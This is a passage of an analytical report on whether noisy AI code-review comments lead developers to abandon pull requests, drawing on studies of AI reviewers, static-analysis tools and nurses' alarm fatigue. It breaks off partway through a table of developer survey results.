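A pull request is more likely to close without merging when only AI reviewers comment on it than when only people do. Chowdhury and colleagues reported this in 2026 and concluded that noisy AI comments were part of the reason. If they are right, noise leads developers to abandon whole pull requests as well as ignore single comments. But they did not measure noise in the pull requests that merged, so their results can't show that noise made a difference.

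### Who commented and what happened next

Coding agents, AI programs that write code and open pull requests, produced every pull request in the study. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which describes the dataset, states that the data end in August 2025, so the tools studied are now more than a year old.

Chowdhury and colleagues found 3,109 pull requests with at least one inline comment, meaning a comment attached to particular lines of code, from a person or a code review tool. They excluded 653 that had a formal verdict, such as an approval or a request for changes, because none of those had only AI reviewers. This left 2,456 to compare.

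| Who left inline comments | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| More AI reviewers than people | 117 | 63.25% | 14.53% | 22.22% |
| Equal numbers of each | 604 | 61.09% | 21.19% | 17.72% |
| More people than AI reviewers | 278 | 67.99% | 14.75% | 17.27% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

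The abandonment rate, the share of pull requests closed without merging, was 34.88 percent in the AI-only group and 21.60 percent in the human-only group. The differences across the table are statistically significant, but the test does not show what caused them.

### The signal ratio

To explain the 98 abandoned pull requests in the AI-only group, Chowdhury and colleagues scored the comments on each one:

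signal ratio = (critical comments + important comments) ÷ all comments

Critical comments concern crashes, failed compilation, security holes or changes that break other code. Important comments concern architecture, performance or maintainability. Anything else counts as noise. If a pull request has one comment about a crash, one about a slow query and three about variable names, its signal ratio is 2/5, or 40 percent.

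Of the 98 abandoned pull requests, 59 (60.2 percent) had a ratio of 30 percent or less, and only 25 reached 60 percent. Twelve of the 13 tools involved averaged below 60 percent, and the exception had reviewed only one pull request. Chowdhury and colleagues describe this as "confirming that low signal-to-noise ratio substantially contributes to PR abandonment", but they caution that correlation does not imply causation.

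The ratio is crude for pull requests with few comments, since one with a single comment can only score 0 or 100 percent. The low-scoring pull requests had between one and eight comments. Even eight are hardly enough to overload anyone, unless the same person was getting many more on other pull requests.

### Where the formula came from

Chowdhury and colleagues took the formula from a 2025 blog post by Jet Xu, *Drowning in AI Code Review Noise?*. Xu suggests that a good tool should score above 60 percent and a great one above 80, and calls any tool below 60 percent "a noise generator". Xu gives no evidence in the post that developers behave differently above or below these thresholds.

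Xu also makes LlamaPReview, an AI reviewer announced in *Introducing LlamaPReview*. Its website, *Evidence-Based AI Code Review for Public Open-Source Repositories*, advertises "low-noise" reviews. The blog post reports signal ratios of 61 percent for LlamaPReview and 21 percent for a competitor, CodeRabbit, on three pull requests from one project.

The 61 percent figure appears to be a mistake. Xu counted 7 of LlamaPReview's 18 comments as critical or important, which is 39 percent. The other 11 make up 61 percent, so the post seems to have reported the share of noise as the share of signal. At 39 percent, Xu's own tool would also count as a noise generator.

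The formula is a reasonable way to describe what a tool's comments are about, despite the commercial interest. But the finding that 12 of 13 tools fell below 60 percent means little without a reason to care about that threshold.

### Why the result does not show that noise causes abandonment

The most serious gap is that nobody scored the 127 AI-only pull requests that merged, so the published results are consistent both with noise making no difference and with noise being harmful. If 76 of the merged pull requests had a ratio of 30 percent or less, the same 60 percent share as among the abandoned ones, then 44 percent of low-signal pull requests and 43 percent of the others would have been abandoned, excluding those still open. Noise would then have made no difference. If only 38 of the merged ones had such a low ratio, the abandonment rates would be 61 and 30 percent, and noise would look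 harmful.

The ratio also depends on the code under review. If a change is sound, an AI reviewer may find only names and formatting to comment on, which gives a ratio of zero, and the maintainers may merge it the same day. A change full of security holes could score 100 percent and deserve to be rejected. A low ratio might therefore even be associated with a higher chance of merging.

Chowdhury and colleagues used keywords to find critical and important comments, then checked the matches by hand. The check would remove irrelevant matches, but it would not recover a comment such as "this loop skips the last item", which reports a real fault but might contain none of the keywords. The method is therefore more likely to understate the signal than to overstate it.

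GitHub's Advanced Security bot, which posts warnings from code scanners, had the most abandoned pull requests, 36 of the 98. Its average ratio was only 27.62 percent, even though security holes count as critical. Either most of its warnings were not about security holes, or the keywords missed many that were. Code scanners traditionally apply fixed rules and do not use a language model, so more than a third of the abandoned pull requests may not have involved an AI reviewer in the usual sense.

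### Neglect before noise

An AI reviewer can comment automatically on a pull request that the maintainers have no interest in. If they write nothing and the pull request eventually closes, it counts as an abandoned AI-only case, even though they would have left it to close regardless of the AI's comments.

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found signs of this in the same dataset. Receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of merging, and they suggest that reviewers choose to put effort into changes that look viable. A comment from a person can also show that someone wants the pull request merged. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests in another sample, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent,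 and who presumably wanted it merged.

The mixed groups in the table support this explanation. Where AI reviewers outnumbered people, 14.53 percent of pull requests were abandoned, compared with 21.60 percent in the human-only group. The rate for the three mixed groups together was 18.6 percent. These differences could be due to chance, and more of the mixed pull requests were still open, so some may have closed later. Still, if noisy AI comments drove people away, the mixed groups should have had clearly higher abandonment than the human-only group. The mixed groups had AI comments too, so the AI-only group stands out because no people commented.

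Even the "AI-only" label is uncertain, because it refers only to inline comments. Li and colleagues list 39,122 general discussion comments and 28,875 review verdicts separately from the 19,450 inline comments. If a maintainer wrote "we don't want this feature" in the general discussion, the pull request could still count as AI-only. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the discussion comments instead. Of the pull requests with discussion comments, 59 percent had comments only from AI tools, compared with 11 percent in the group that Chowdhury and colleagues analysed. On agent-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues also found 588 comments from automated accounts that the dataset attributed to people.

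The choice of coding agent could also explain part of the gap. Nachuma and Zibran report that 82.6 percent of all pull requests by OpenAI Codex were merged, compared with 43.0 percent of those by GitHub Copilot. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* reports that Copilot's pull requests drew the most comments from both bots and people, so it isn't clear whether the human-only or the AI-only group contained more of them. Chowdhury and colleagues did not adjust for the agent. If both groups contained only pull requests by these two agents, Codex would have to have written about 64 percent of the human-only group and 5 percent of the AI-only group to account for the whole gap in merge rates. That split seems unlikely, but a smaller difference would still distort the comparison.

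Finally, a coding agent may have to respond to the comments. It doesn't get tired of false alarms, although the person supervising it might. Li and colleagues note that some coding agents could not yet act on review comments, so a comment may have gone unanswered for that reason alone.

### What else makes pull requests go silent

Noisy comments in AI-only reviews could explain very little of the abandonment in this dataset. About 21.6 percent of its 33,596 pull requests, or roughly 7,250, closed without merging. The 98 AI-only cases make up just over 1 percent of these unmerged pull requests.

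Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) read a sample of the unmerged pull requests for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and could classify 562. The largest group, 228, had no meaningful human involvement before they closed. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests, and 99 failed automated tests or builds. In 24 cases, maintainers had said they did not want the feature. Noisy feedback was not among the categories, but it could explain some of the first group, because people who stop reading comments rarely say so.

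Ehsani and colleagues also found that the number of review comments did not predict whether a pull request was merged, once they accounted for the size of the change and failed checks. Each extra failed check lowered the odds of merging by about 15 percent. The comment result is evidence against a simple effect of comment volume, but they did not separate AI comments from human ones or important comments from trivial ones.

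Many closures are weak evidence of the quality of either the code or the review. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected pull requests on which people had commented. Only 35.7 percent had clearly failed on technical grounds. Another 31.2 percent were closed for workflow reasons, such as being replaced by another change, and 33.1 percent had no visible reason for closure. Of the 326 unmerged bug fixes in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), 9.2 percent had closed automatically after long inactivity.

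Developers sometimes open pull requests they don't intend to merge. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes some who did so to try out a coding agent or to trigger automated tests. In another case, the coding agent Devin posted that it was closing a pull request because of inactivity. Chowdhury and colleagues would count all of these as abandoned.

The same problems occur outside agent-written code. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) studied 19 projects that use a bot to label pull requests as stale, by default after 60 days without activity. They read 1,500 general discussions and attributed 76.6 percent of the stalls to problems of collaboration and availability. In 17.8 percent, the author and reviewer had not interacted at all. The author had stopped responding in 15.4 percent and the reviewer in 14.9 percent. Fatigue from noisy comments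 could explain why some authors went silent, but not why reviewers failed to reply.

Reviewers also turn away changes that would take too much work to assess. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that reviewers were more likely to put off or reject AI-written pull requests that lacked a clear purpose, evidence of testing or a person responsible for the code. This extra work comes from the pull request itself, before any AI reviewer has commented.

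### Evidence from projects that adopted AI review

If AI comments often caused abandonment, merge rates should fall when a team adopts an AI reviewer. At one company, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent while the merge rate stayed stable, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). However, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, which could have hidden a fall in the merge rate. Employees may also be less free than volunteers to abandon a change.

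Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer in public Python projects. They estimated how likely an open pull request was to merge at any given moment. With a Copilot review, that likelihood was 4.2 percent higher than without one for pull requests from human accounts, and 21.5 percent lower for those from bot accounts.

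The result for bots is consistent with Chowdhury and colleagues, but the lower rate may only show that bots' pull requests merge slowly in general, because the comparison group was every pull request that Copilot had not reviewed, including those by people. Most of these bots also followed fixed rules for routine tasks, unlike coding agents. The result for human accounts is only weak evidence against widespread harm from AI comments, because Copilot did not review a random selection of pull requests and nobody measured how noisy its comments were.

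### A comparison that would test the claim

The easiest improvement would be to score the 127 merged AI-only pull requests the same way as the 98 abandoned ones. Scorers should not know which pull requests had merged, and should also judge whether each comment was correct. Researchers could then compare pull requests from the same project and coding agent, with similar size and test results. With only 225 cases, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 percentage points or more in the share of low-signal pull requests.

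Even a clear difference could come from the code, because better code leaves fewer important things to comment on. An experiment would solve this problem. An AI reviewer would examine every pull request in the same way, but it would post only the comments it ranked as important in a randomly chosen half of the projects, and add the trivial ones in the rest. Randomising whole projects would be better than randomising single pull requests, because a developer tired of noise on one pull request may ignore comments on the next.

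Researchers would compare how many pull requests closed without merging in each half. They would also need to identify duplicates and trial runs without knowing which version of the reviewer a project had. Detecting a fall in abandonment from 35 to 30 percent would take about 1,400 pull requests in each half, and probably more, since pull requests from the same project tend to have similar outcomes.

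Both halves would receive the same important comments, so the experiment could also test for a cry-wolf effect. If developers in the quieter projects fixed more of the faults flagged in these comments and abandoned fewer pull requests, there would be good reason to think that noise contributes to abandonment. If they abandoned fewer pull requests but fixed no more of the faults, the trivial comments might be doing harm in some other way, such as by making each change take longer to finish.

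## What happens when a review tool is changed or used for longer

Companies that run review tools can change a tool and see whether developers respond differently, which researchers working from public repositories cannot do. Their accounts suggest that noise does lead developers to ignore warnings. But the largest change in response came at Facebook, where developers went from fixing almost none of a checker's warnings to fixing more than 70 percent after the company began showing the warnings at a different time, even though the checker was no more accurate than before.

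### Rule-based checkers

Static analysis tools check code for bugs without running it. They apply fixed rules, such as "a program must release every lock it acquires." Their makers had to deal with false alarms long before language models could review code.

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), an account by the developers of the commercial checker Coverity, reports that when more than about 30 percent of warnings were false, users began to ignore the tool and overlooked true bugs among the false ones. As their trust fell, they also labeled complicated true warnings as false, which lowered their trust further. If the first three or so warnings were false, people tended to dismiss the tool. Coverity aimed to keep false warnings below 20 percent in its established checks, and usually preferred fewer false warnings to finding more bugs.

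True warnings could start the same decline, because users often called a warning false when they did not understand it. One programmer insisted that the C standard lets a program write one place past the end of an array, which it does not. For years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because these errors were so hard to explain. Trust depended on how many warnings users thought were false, which could be many more than actually were.

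This clearly describes a cry-wolf effect in code checking, but it is based on a vendor's impressions of its customers, with no counts to support the 30 percent figure. The figure also does not support the 70 percent threshold from laboratory research, because that threshold concerned overall reliability rather than precision.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs, a checker for Java code, part of Google developers' routine. In 2006, Google ran it every night and listed the results on a dashboard that few people used. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44 percent, but fixed only 16 percent because many of the real bugs were not important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, but stopped in 2011 when it replaced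 its review tool.

Noise was one reason for dropping them, since developers had lost confidence after too many warnings they did not want to act on. Another was that developers could customise the results, so they had inconsistent views of the same analysis. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, add that some results arrived late or were out of date. By 2014 only 35 Google developers were running FindBugs from the command line, and 20 of them had run it just once.

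Tricorder, the platform that followed, posts warnings from many separate checkers during code review. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no action on it, even if it is correct, and requires that these make up less than 10 percent of each checker's warnings. This definition suits a team that runs a tool, but it can't help explain why developers ignore warnings, because it counts every ignored warning as a false positive.

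In Tricorder, a reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author to deal with a warning, and either the reviewer or the author can click "Not useful". If a checker's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10 percent, the Tricorder team disables the checker until its owner improves it. This had happened several times by 2018, when people were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day across all checkers. Developers can also skip a warning without clicking either button, so the low overall ratio doesn't show that few warnings are ignored.

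Google also found that wording could change how developers responded to a correct warning. One check warned developers that they had passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody clicked "Not useful" and complained that the warning was wrong. The actual problem was that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developer had used another. The team rewrote the message to explain this, and the complaints stopped. For another checker, Sadowski and colleagues attribute 75 percent of the bug reports filed through Tricorder to misreadings of its messages.

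### The same warnings at a different time

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, a tool that checks code for errors such as those that crash mobile apps. At first, Facebook ran it once a night on all the code for its Android app. The Infer team examined the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 warnings to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The team believed fewer than 20 percent of its warnings were false, yet developers acted on almost none. The team then had Infer check each proposed change and comment during code review. The analysis and the rate of false warnings stayed the same, but developers now fixed over 70 percent.

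False alarms are a poor explanation for the first result. The team estimated that at least four in five of the warnings were true, and a list of 20 or 30 shared among several people is hardly enough to tire anyone. Facebook's developers instead pointed to the effort of switching from one problem to another. An old bug might also be unrelated to their current work or belong to someone who had left the company. A comment during review usually reaches the person who just wrote the code and still remembers it. Checking and fixing the problem then takes less effort, so by the response rule more warnings are worth acting on at the same precision.

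The change may have involved more than timing. Infer's nightly run covered code that was already in use, where testing and complaints had probably exposed the worst bugs. Google saw this effect when it surveyed developers about one set of errors. They called 74 percent of the errors real problems when the errors stopped new code from compiling, but only 21 percent when they were in code that Google had already accepted. Infer's nightly warnings could therefore have been as accurate as the later ones but less important. The near-zero fix rate for the nightly warnings is also based on very few warnings, although chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between that rate and the later 70 percent.

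AI reviewers already comment during review, so bad timing is unlikely to be the main reason developers leave so many of their comments unaddressed. A slow reviewer could still miss the discussion of a change. The Infer team aimed for comments to arrive in 15 to 20 minutes on average, because a comment that arrives after an hour or more may be too late.

### Precision against recall

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real faults that a review tool reports. It usually falls when designers raise precision by posting only the tool's highest-confidence comments.

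Suppose a set of changes contains 10 faults. On a noisy setting, an AI reviewer posts 30 comments, nine of them correct, giving it 30 percent precision and 90 percent recall. On a quiet setting, it posts eight comments, six of them correct, giving it 75 percent precision and 60 percent recall. Developers who check every comment will catch nine faults with the noisy setting and six with the quiet one. The quiet setting catches more only if the noise leads developers to ignore more than a third of the correct comments on the noisy setting.

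A company can have good reason to favour precision and choose the quiet setting even if false alarms don't make developers skip comments. The noisy setting produces 22 more comments and finds three more faults. If each comment takes 4 minutes to check, developers spend 88 more minutes to find those three faults, or about 29 minutes per fault, which may be more time than some faults are worth.

OpenAI favored precision over recall in the AI reviewer it uses on its own code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard even if it works, so they accepted a modest loss of recall. They let each team adjust the balance by writing instructions that request only the most critical and certain faults or as many findings as possible. For the automated checks used in training code-writing models, they recommend favoring recall, because missing a mistake there is worse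 than raising a false alarm.

The trade-off between catching faults and raising false alarms is not fixed. OpenAI found that a model that could read the whole repository and run code caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines. Facebook tolerated more false warnings about security than about other types of fault. It also sent security warnings to a specialist on call, who could decide whether to comment on the change, so the code's author was spared some unhelpful warnings.

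Developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, often with the help of the company's coding agent, Codex. This is far above the rates in public repositories, but the post gives no earlier figure from a noisier version, so it doesn't show that favoring precision led developers to act on a larger share of comments. OpenAI also had people judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They found fewer incorrect or unimportant comments from the specially trained reviewer than from a general model that saw only the changed lines. This shows that the tool became less noisy, but it doesn't show that developers paid more attention to it.

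Authors also acted less often on comments about AI-written code. They made a change after 46 percent of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 percent on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both. The gap could mean that the reviewer's comments on AI-written code are wrong more often, or that people are less willing to question code they did not write.

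### Atlassian's filter

Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, has published the most detailed evaluation of an AI reviewer inside a company. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works in three steps. A language model drafts comments using the code change, its description and any linked task. A second model removes comments that don't match the change. A smaller model then estimates how likely each remaining comment is to lead to an edit, and the tool posts only those that are likely enough. Atlassian trained this smaller model on more than 50,000 of the tool's earlier comments, each labelled by whether the code had changed afterwards.

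Over a year, the tool posted more than 54,000 comments in over 1,900 repositories. The main result comes from a single week in July 2025, when 38.70 percent of its comments led to a code change, compared with 44.45 percent of human comments. This gap is much smaller than the gaps in public repositories. However, the measure depends on whether the code's author edited the commented lines, which can happen for unrelated reasons. Atlassian also requires a colleague to review every change, so its developers may be more used to acting on comments than volunteers are.

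The filter was trained to raise this same response rate. It could do so by removing either bad comments or correct ones that developers tend to skip. If a tired team had stopped acting on accurate security warnings, the filter would learn to withhold them. The response rate would then rise, but the vulnerabilities would remain in the code.

Atlassian reports in a blog post that developers acted on about 40 percent of comments with the first version of the filter. When the company extended the tool from a limited number of repositories to all of them, the rate fell to about 33 percent. Atlassian attributed the drop to the filter, which had been trained on only about 10,000 comments from the original repositories. After the company retrained it on about 53,000 comments from all its repositories, the rate returned to about 40 percent.

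Atlassian describes the recovery as quick. Lasting distrust would have delayed it, so developers had not given up on the tool, at least over this period. The figures don't show whether developers paid less attention to good comments while the rate was low. Many of the people counted in the lower rate were new to the tool, and the retrained filter chose different comments for them, so comment quality alone could explain both the fall and the recovery.

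The evaluation also found that pull requests with comments from the AI reviewer received an average of 2.87 human comments, compared with 4.45 on the rest. Their median time from opening to completion was 14.35 hours, compared with 20.73. Atlassian did not assign the tool's comments at random, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of change. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also tracked both measures weekly from a year before the wide rollout to about six months after it, and both fell. That makes a difference between the two groups a less likely explanation, but the analysis had no comparison repositories without the tool, so other changes at Atlassian around the same time could have contributed.

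Some of the paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. It reports an average of 2.1 AI comments per pull request and 43,633 pull requests with AI comments, which would make about 92,000 comments, not the 54,000 it reports. The counts cover slightly different periods, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

A fall in human comments can be good or bad. The AI reviewer may have raised the same points first, which would save people work. Yet in a separate test on 1,468 older pull requests, only 7 percent received an AI comment that closely matched a human one in place and meaning, so duplication may not explain much of the fall. Colleagues may instead have relied on the tool to cover the basics and looked less carefully themselves.

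Discussion on pull requests also fell when projects adopted older review bots, according to *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021), which studied 1,194 open-source projects for a year before and after adoption. The bots mostly reported how much of the code the tests covered. After adoption, projects also merged more pull requests each month and closed fewer without merging. In interviews, developers said the bots' reports gave maintainers more confidence to merge. This is some evidence against the idea that automated comments in general drive contributors away, but a test-coverage figure is a measurement, so it is much less likely to be wrong than an AI reviewer's opinion.

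### The experiment at TATA 1mg

The Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg ran a controlled experiment with its own AI reviewer in July and August 2024. The experiment, reported in *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025), divided pull requests into three groups of about 240. Only one group received AI reviews. Comparing the other two let the researchers see how much review times varied without the tool.

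Review times varied a great deal. The average was 198 hours with the AI reviewer, and 240 and 278 hours in the two control groups. The control groups differed from each other almost as much as the AI group differed from the nearer one. The medians are more convincing, at about 25 minutes with the AI reviewer and 46 and 47 minutes without it. These results leave out the largest quarter of pull requests and the smallest tenth.

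Khare and colleagues did not report how often developers acted on the tool's comments, so we can't tell from the experiment whether developers ignored them. A shorter review might mean that the code's author fixed simple faults before a colleague looked, or that the colleague looked less closely. They also tested an early version of the tool. A later design discards low-confidence comments and merges overlapping ones, but the experiment did not compare noisy and quiet versions.

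### What companies choose to publish

TATA 1mg sells its reviewer to other companies, OpenAI sells access to Codex, and Atlassian put its reviewer on general sale in October 2025 and promotes it with figures from its research paper. All three have an interest in showing that developers welcome the comments and that work moves faster, and they can choose which period and measure to present. In another promotional post, Atlassian says the tool cut the time to complete a pull request by 45 percent, or more than a day. The paper reports a cut of 30.8 percent, or about six hours between medians. The two figures may cover different periods or use different averages, but a buyer who saw only the post would expect a much larger effect.

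Complaints about noise can also help to sell a tool. Atlassian quotes a customer who found its reviewer more careful than CodeRabbit, which the customer said gave the team too much information. A company's unfavorable findings about its own tool are easier to believe, such as Atlassian's fall to 33 percent when it extended the tool to new repositories. OpenAI's figure of 52.7 percent also means that nearly half of the comments led to no change, even though the company's own researchers had built the reviewer to be worth reading.

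In their accounts, none of the three companies reports how many teams switched off or muted the AI reviewer. This omission matters because the response rate can rise when teams that ignore most comments stop using the tool. Suppose 10 teams act on half of their comments, another 10 act on a tenth, and every team receives the same number of comments. The overall response rate is 30 percent. If the second 10 teams switch the tool off, the rate rises to 50 percent, although no developer has become more responsive. Publishing the number of teams still using the reviewer alongside the response rate would make this effect easy to see.

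### Growing acceptance of AI-written code

Few studies follow the same developers for months, as *Habituation at the Gate* did with 400 people who reviewed pull requests by coding agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analyzed the same 11,429 reviews, and two researchers worked on both papers, so it is not an independent confirmation.

The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths to see how behaviour changed with practice. The last row of the table comes from Yu and colleagues, and the other rows come from *Habituation at the Gate*.

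| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Words per comment | 17.6 | 17.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points. Yu and colleagues found a rise of 14.9 points among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. In their later reviews, 52 percent of people approved more often than in their earlier ones, 28 percent approved less often, and the rest approved at the same rate.

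People commented less often, but their comments stayed about as long and detailed as before. *Habituation at the Gate* reports 28 percent fewer words per review and interprets this as declining effort. Yu and colleagues found no clear decline in the length of comments, the variety of their vocabulary, their technical detail or how often they asked for something specific. Both results can be true because the first counts words across a whole review, while the second describes individual comments.

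In *Habituation at the Gate*, reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those with steady approval rates wrote no less. The first group may have stopped looking for faults, or they may have read just as carefully and had less to write because the code they were sent had fewer faults.

The researchers tried to rule out some other explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so people had not simply become more lenient. A person's experience still predicted approval after the researchers accounted for the calendar date, which counts against the idea that all coding agents had improved with time. This last check is not decisive, because each reviewer's experience necessarily increases with the date. People may also have learned to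 give the agents better instructions. Neither study measured the quality of the code or counted the bugs that surfaced after merging, so it is unclear from either whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

Workload may have played a part too. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones. The data don't show how much of that time reviewers spent reading, but a growing backlog would give people a reason to approve changes quickly.

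Even if the extra approvals were careless, they would not be a case of crying wolf. Suppose a coding agent's last 50 pull requests were sound, and a reviewer approves the next one after a glance, missing a security hole. The reviewer had stopped checking because of the good results, and had no warning about the hole. This is closer to reliance than to a failure of compliance. In a cry-wolf case, an AI reviewer would have pointed out the hole, and the person would have skipped the comment because its last 50 comments had been wrong.

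The two failures also need different remedies. Removing false alarms should help people who have stopped reading an AI reviewer's comments. It would do little for people who approve AI-written code too readily, and could make them less careful if they took the absence of comments as a sign that the code was safe.

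## What nurses and developers say they do

Nurses say that they and their colleagues ignore some alarms, and many blame false alarms. Software developers have similar complaints about AI comments, but hardly any say they mostly ignore them. Interviews and surveys can show why someone ignored a warning, but they are much less reliable on how often this happens. Video can't show the reason, and code repositories show it only when somebody writes a reply.

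### Why nurses say they silence or ignore alarms

For *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses at three teaching hospitals in southwest China. One said that if a patient had been there for several days and the same alarm kept sounding, "I would just press the button to silence it", without checking. Another said that after many false alarms nurses start to assume the next one is false too, and respond more slowly. The second nurse describes learned distrust. The first nurse didn't say that the repeated alarm was false, so that response could equally be learned distrust, habituation or an informed guess about a familiar patient.

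A third nurse compared alarm fatigue to building up a tolerance, so that "your threshold for alarms increases". This refers to the nurse's threshold for reacting, not the limit set on the monitor. As it rises, the nurse reacts to fewer of the same alarms and may ignore some true ones.

The same person may ignore some alarms and take great care over others. The nurse who described silencing a repeated alarm also told Zhu and colleagues about a patient whose alarms were mostly false. The nurse wanted to mute the monitor but left the sound on, and then the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. The nurse thought the patient could have died if the monitor had been muted.

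Some of the most serious accounts were about other people. One nurse had seen colleagues switch off blood pressure monitoring to keep it from sounding alarms, and another described a man who seemed not to see or hear a device alarming in front of him. People may be more open about their colleagues' behavior than their own, but they can't know what a colleague noticed or decided.

Nurses also gave reasons unrelated to false alarms. One remembered being so tired that he pressed the mute button mechanically, when he would normally have called the doctor or adjusted the limits. Another complained that the alarm settings on old monitors took a long time to find.

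Liu and colleagues interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers in Beijing. An intensive care manager said that a patient's cough can set off the ventilator alarm, which may stop before anyone arrives, so he might gradually stop paying attention to it. Such an alarm can be accurate but require no action. Another nurse said that when several alarms sounded at once, she dealt with the emergencies first, a choice that reflects workload.

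Liu and colleagues asked nurses whether they had experienced alarm fatigue and what led to it. Questions like these encourage people to describe any slow response as fatigue. Liu and colleagues also note that nurses with worse fatigue may have been more eager to take part.

### Tracing the 93 percent figure

*Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (Lewandowska, Weisbrot and colleagues, 2020) reports that 93 percent of nurses believed alarm fatigue can lead to silencing or ignoring alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review that cites this study, words the finding more strongly. It states that 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue "led to silencing or ignoring alarms", which sounds as if nearly every nurse had done this or seen it happen.

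Christensen, Dodds and colleagues (2014) approached the 48 nursing staff of a 13-bed critical-care unit in regional Australia for their survey, *Alarm setting for the critically ill patient*. According to the abstract, 93 percent agreed that alarm fatigue "can result in alarm desensitisation and the disabling of alarms".

The nurses were therefore agreeing that something can happen rather than reporting what they had done, so even a nurse who had never silenced an alarm could agree. The figure also represents no more than about 45 people on one unit.

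Christensen and colleagues also report that 81 percent of respondents in the same survey named false alarms and badly set alarms as the key factors in alarm fatigue. The 2020 review attributes this 81 percent to false alarms alone, which makes the survey seem to support the false-alarm explanation more strongly than it does.

The 2020 review also summarises four surveys based on a questionnaire from the Healthcare Technology Foundation. Across the surveys, between 79 and 100 percent of nurses agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust in alarm systems and cause staff to turn alarms off inappropriately. This statement combines two claims, so a nurse who distrusts the alarms but never turns them off cannot answer accurately. *Critical care nurses’ knowledge of alarm fatigue and practices towards alarms* (Casey, Avalos and Dowling, 2018), the largest of the four, covered 166 nurses in six Irish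 hospitals. While 81 percent agreed with the statement, 89 percent said they always adjusted the alarm limits at the start of a shift. If everyone answered both questions, at least 70 percent must have described a general problem while reporting that they themselves were diligent.

### When the question is about the nurse's own conduct

Surveys that ask nurses about their own behavior produce figures much lower than 93 percent. *Critical Care Nurses’ Practices in Clinical Alarm Management* (Farajalla, Farajallah and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 146 nurses at three government hospitals in the southern West Bank. About 45 percent said they ignored alarms at least sometimes, and 12 percent said they did often or always.

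Even these answers are hard to interpret. Nurses rated the statement "I ignore alarms every time they beep" from "never" to "always", so it isn't clear what "sometimes" means. A researcher was also present while the nurses filled in the form, which may have discouraged frank answers.

*Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (Lewandowska, Mędrzycka-Dąbrowska and colleagues, 2023) reports that 22.7 percent of 400 nurses in Poland said repeated alarms made them indifferent. This is closer to desensitisation than the other measures, but a nurse who feels indifferent may still get up and check the alarm.

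Joshi and colleagues also surveyed nurses in the newborn unit where they filmed. In the survey, 23 percent of nurses said they responded to a critical alarm by going straight to the room. On film, 26 percent of alarms brought a nurse into the room within 90 seconds. These similar figures don't confirm each other, because the first is a share of nurses and the second is a share of alarms. The film result would be the same whether a quarter of the nurses went every time or all of them went a quarter of the time. The second possibility is closer to what the nurses described, since they said they looked at their handheld device first and used what they knew about the infant to decide whether to go.

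### What developers say about AI comments

The largest survey of developers in this report is from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors work at Microsoft, and the study took place at one large, unnamed software company. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a lot of code. In July and August 2026, they then emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code at the company, and 2,590 (9 percent) gave usable answers.

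Between 963 and 1,214 people answered each question about problems with AI review. The table shows how many said they ran into each problem at least half the time.

| Problem | Respondents |
|---|---|
| AI comments did not catch all the important issues | 54% |
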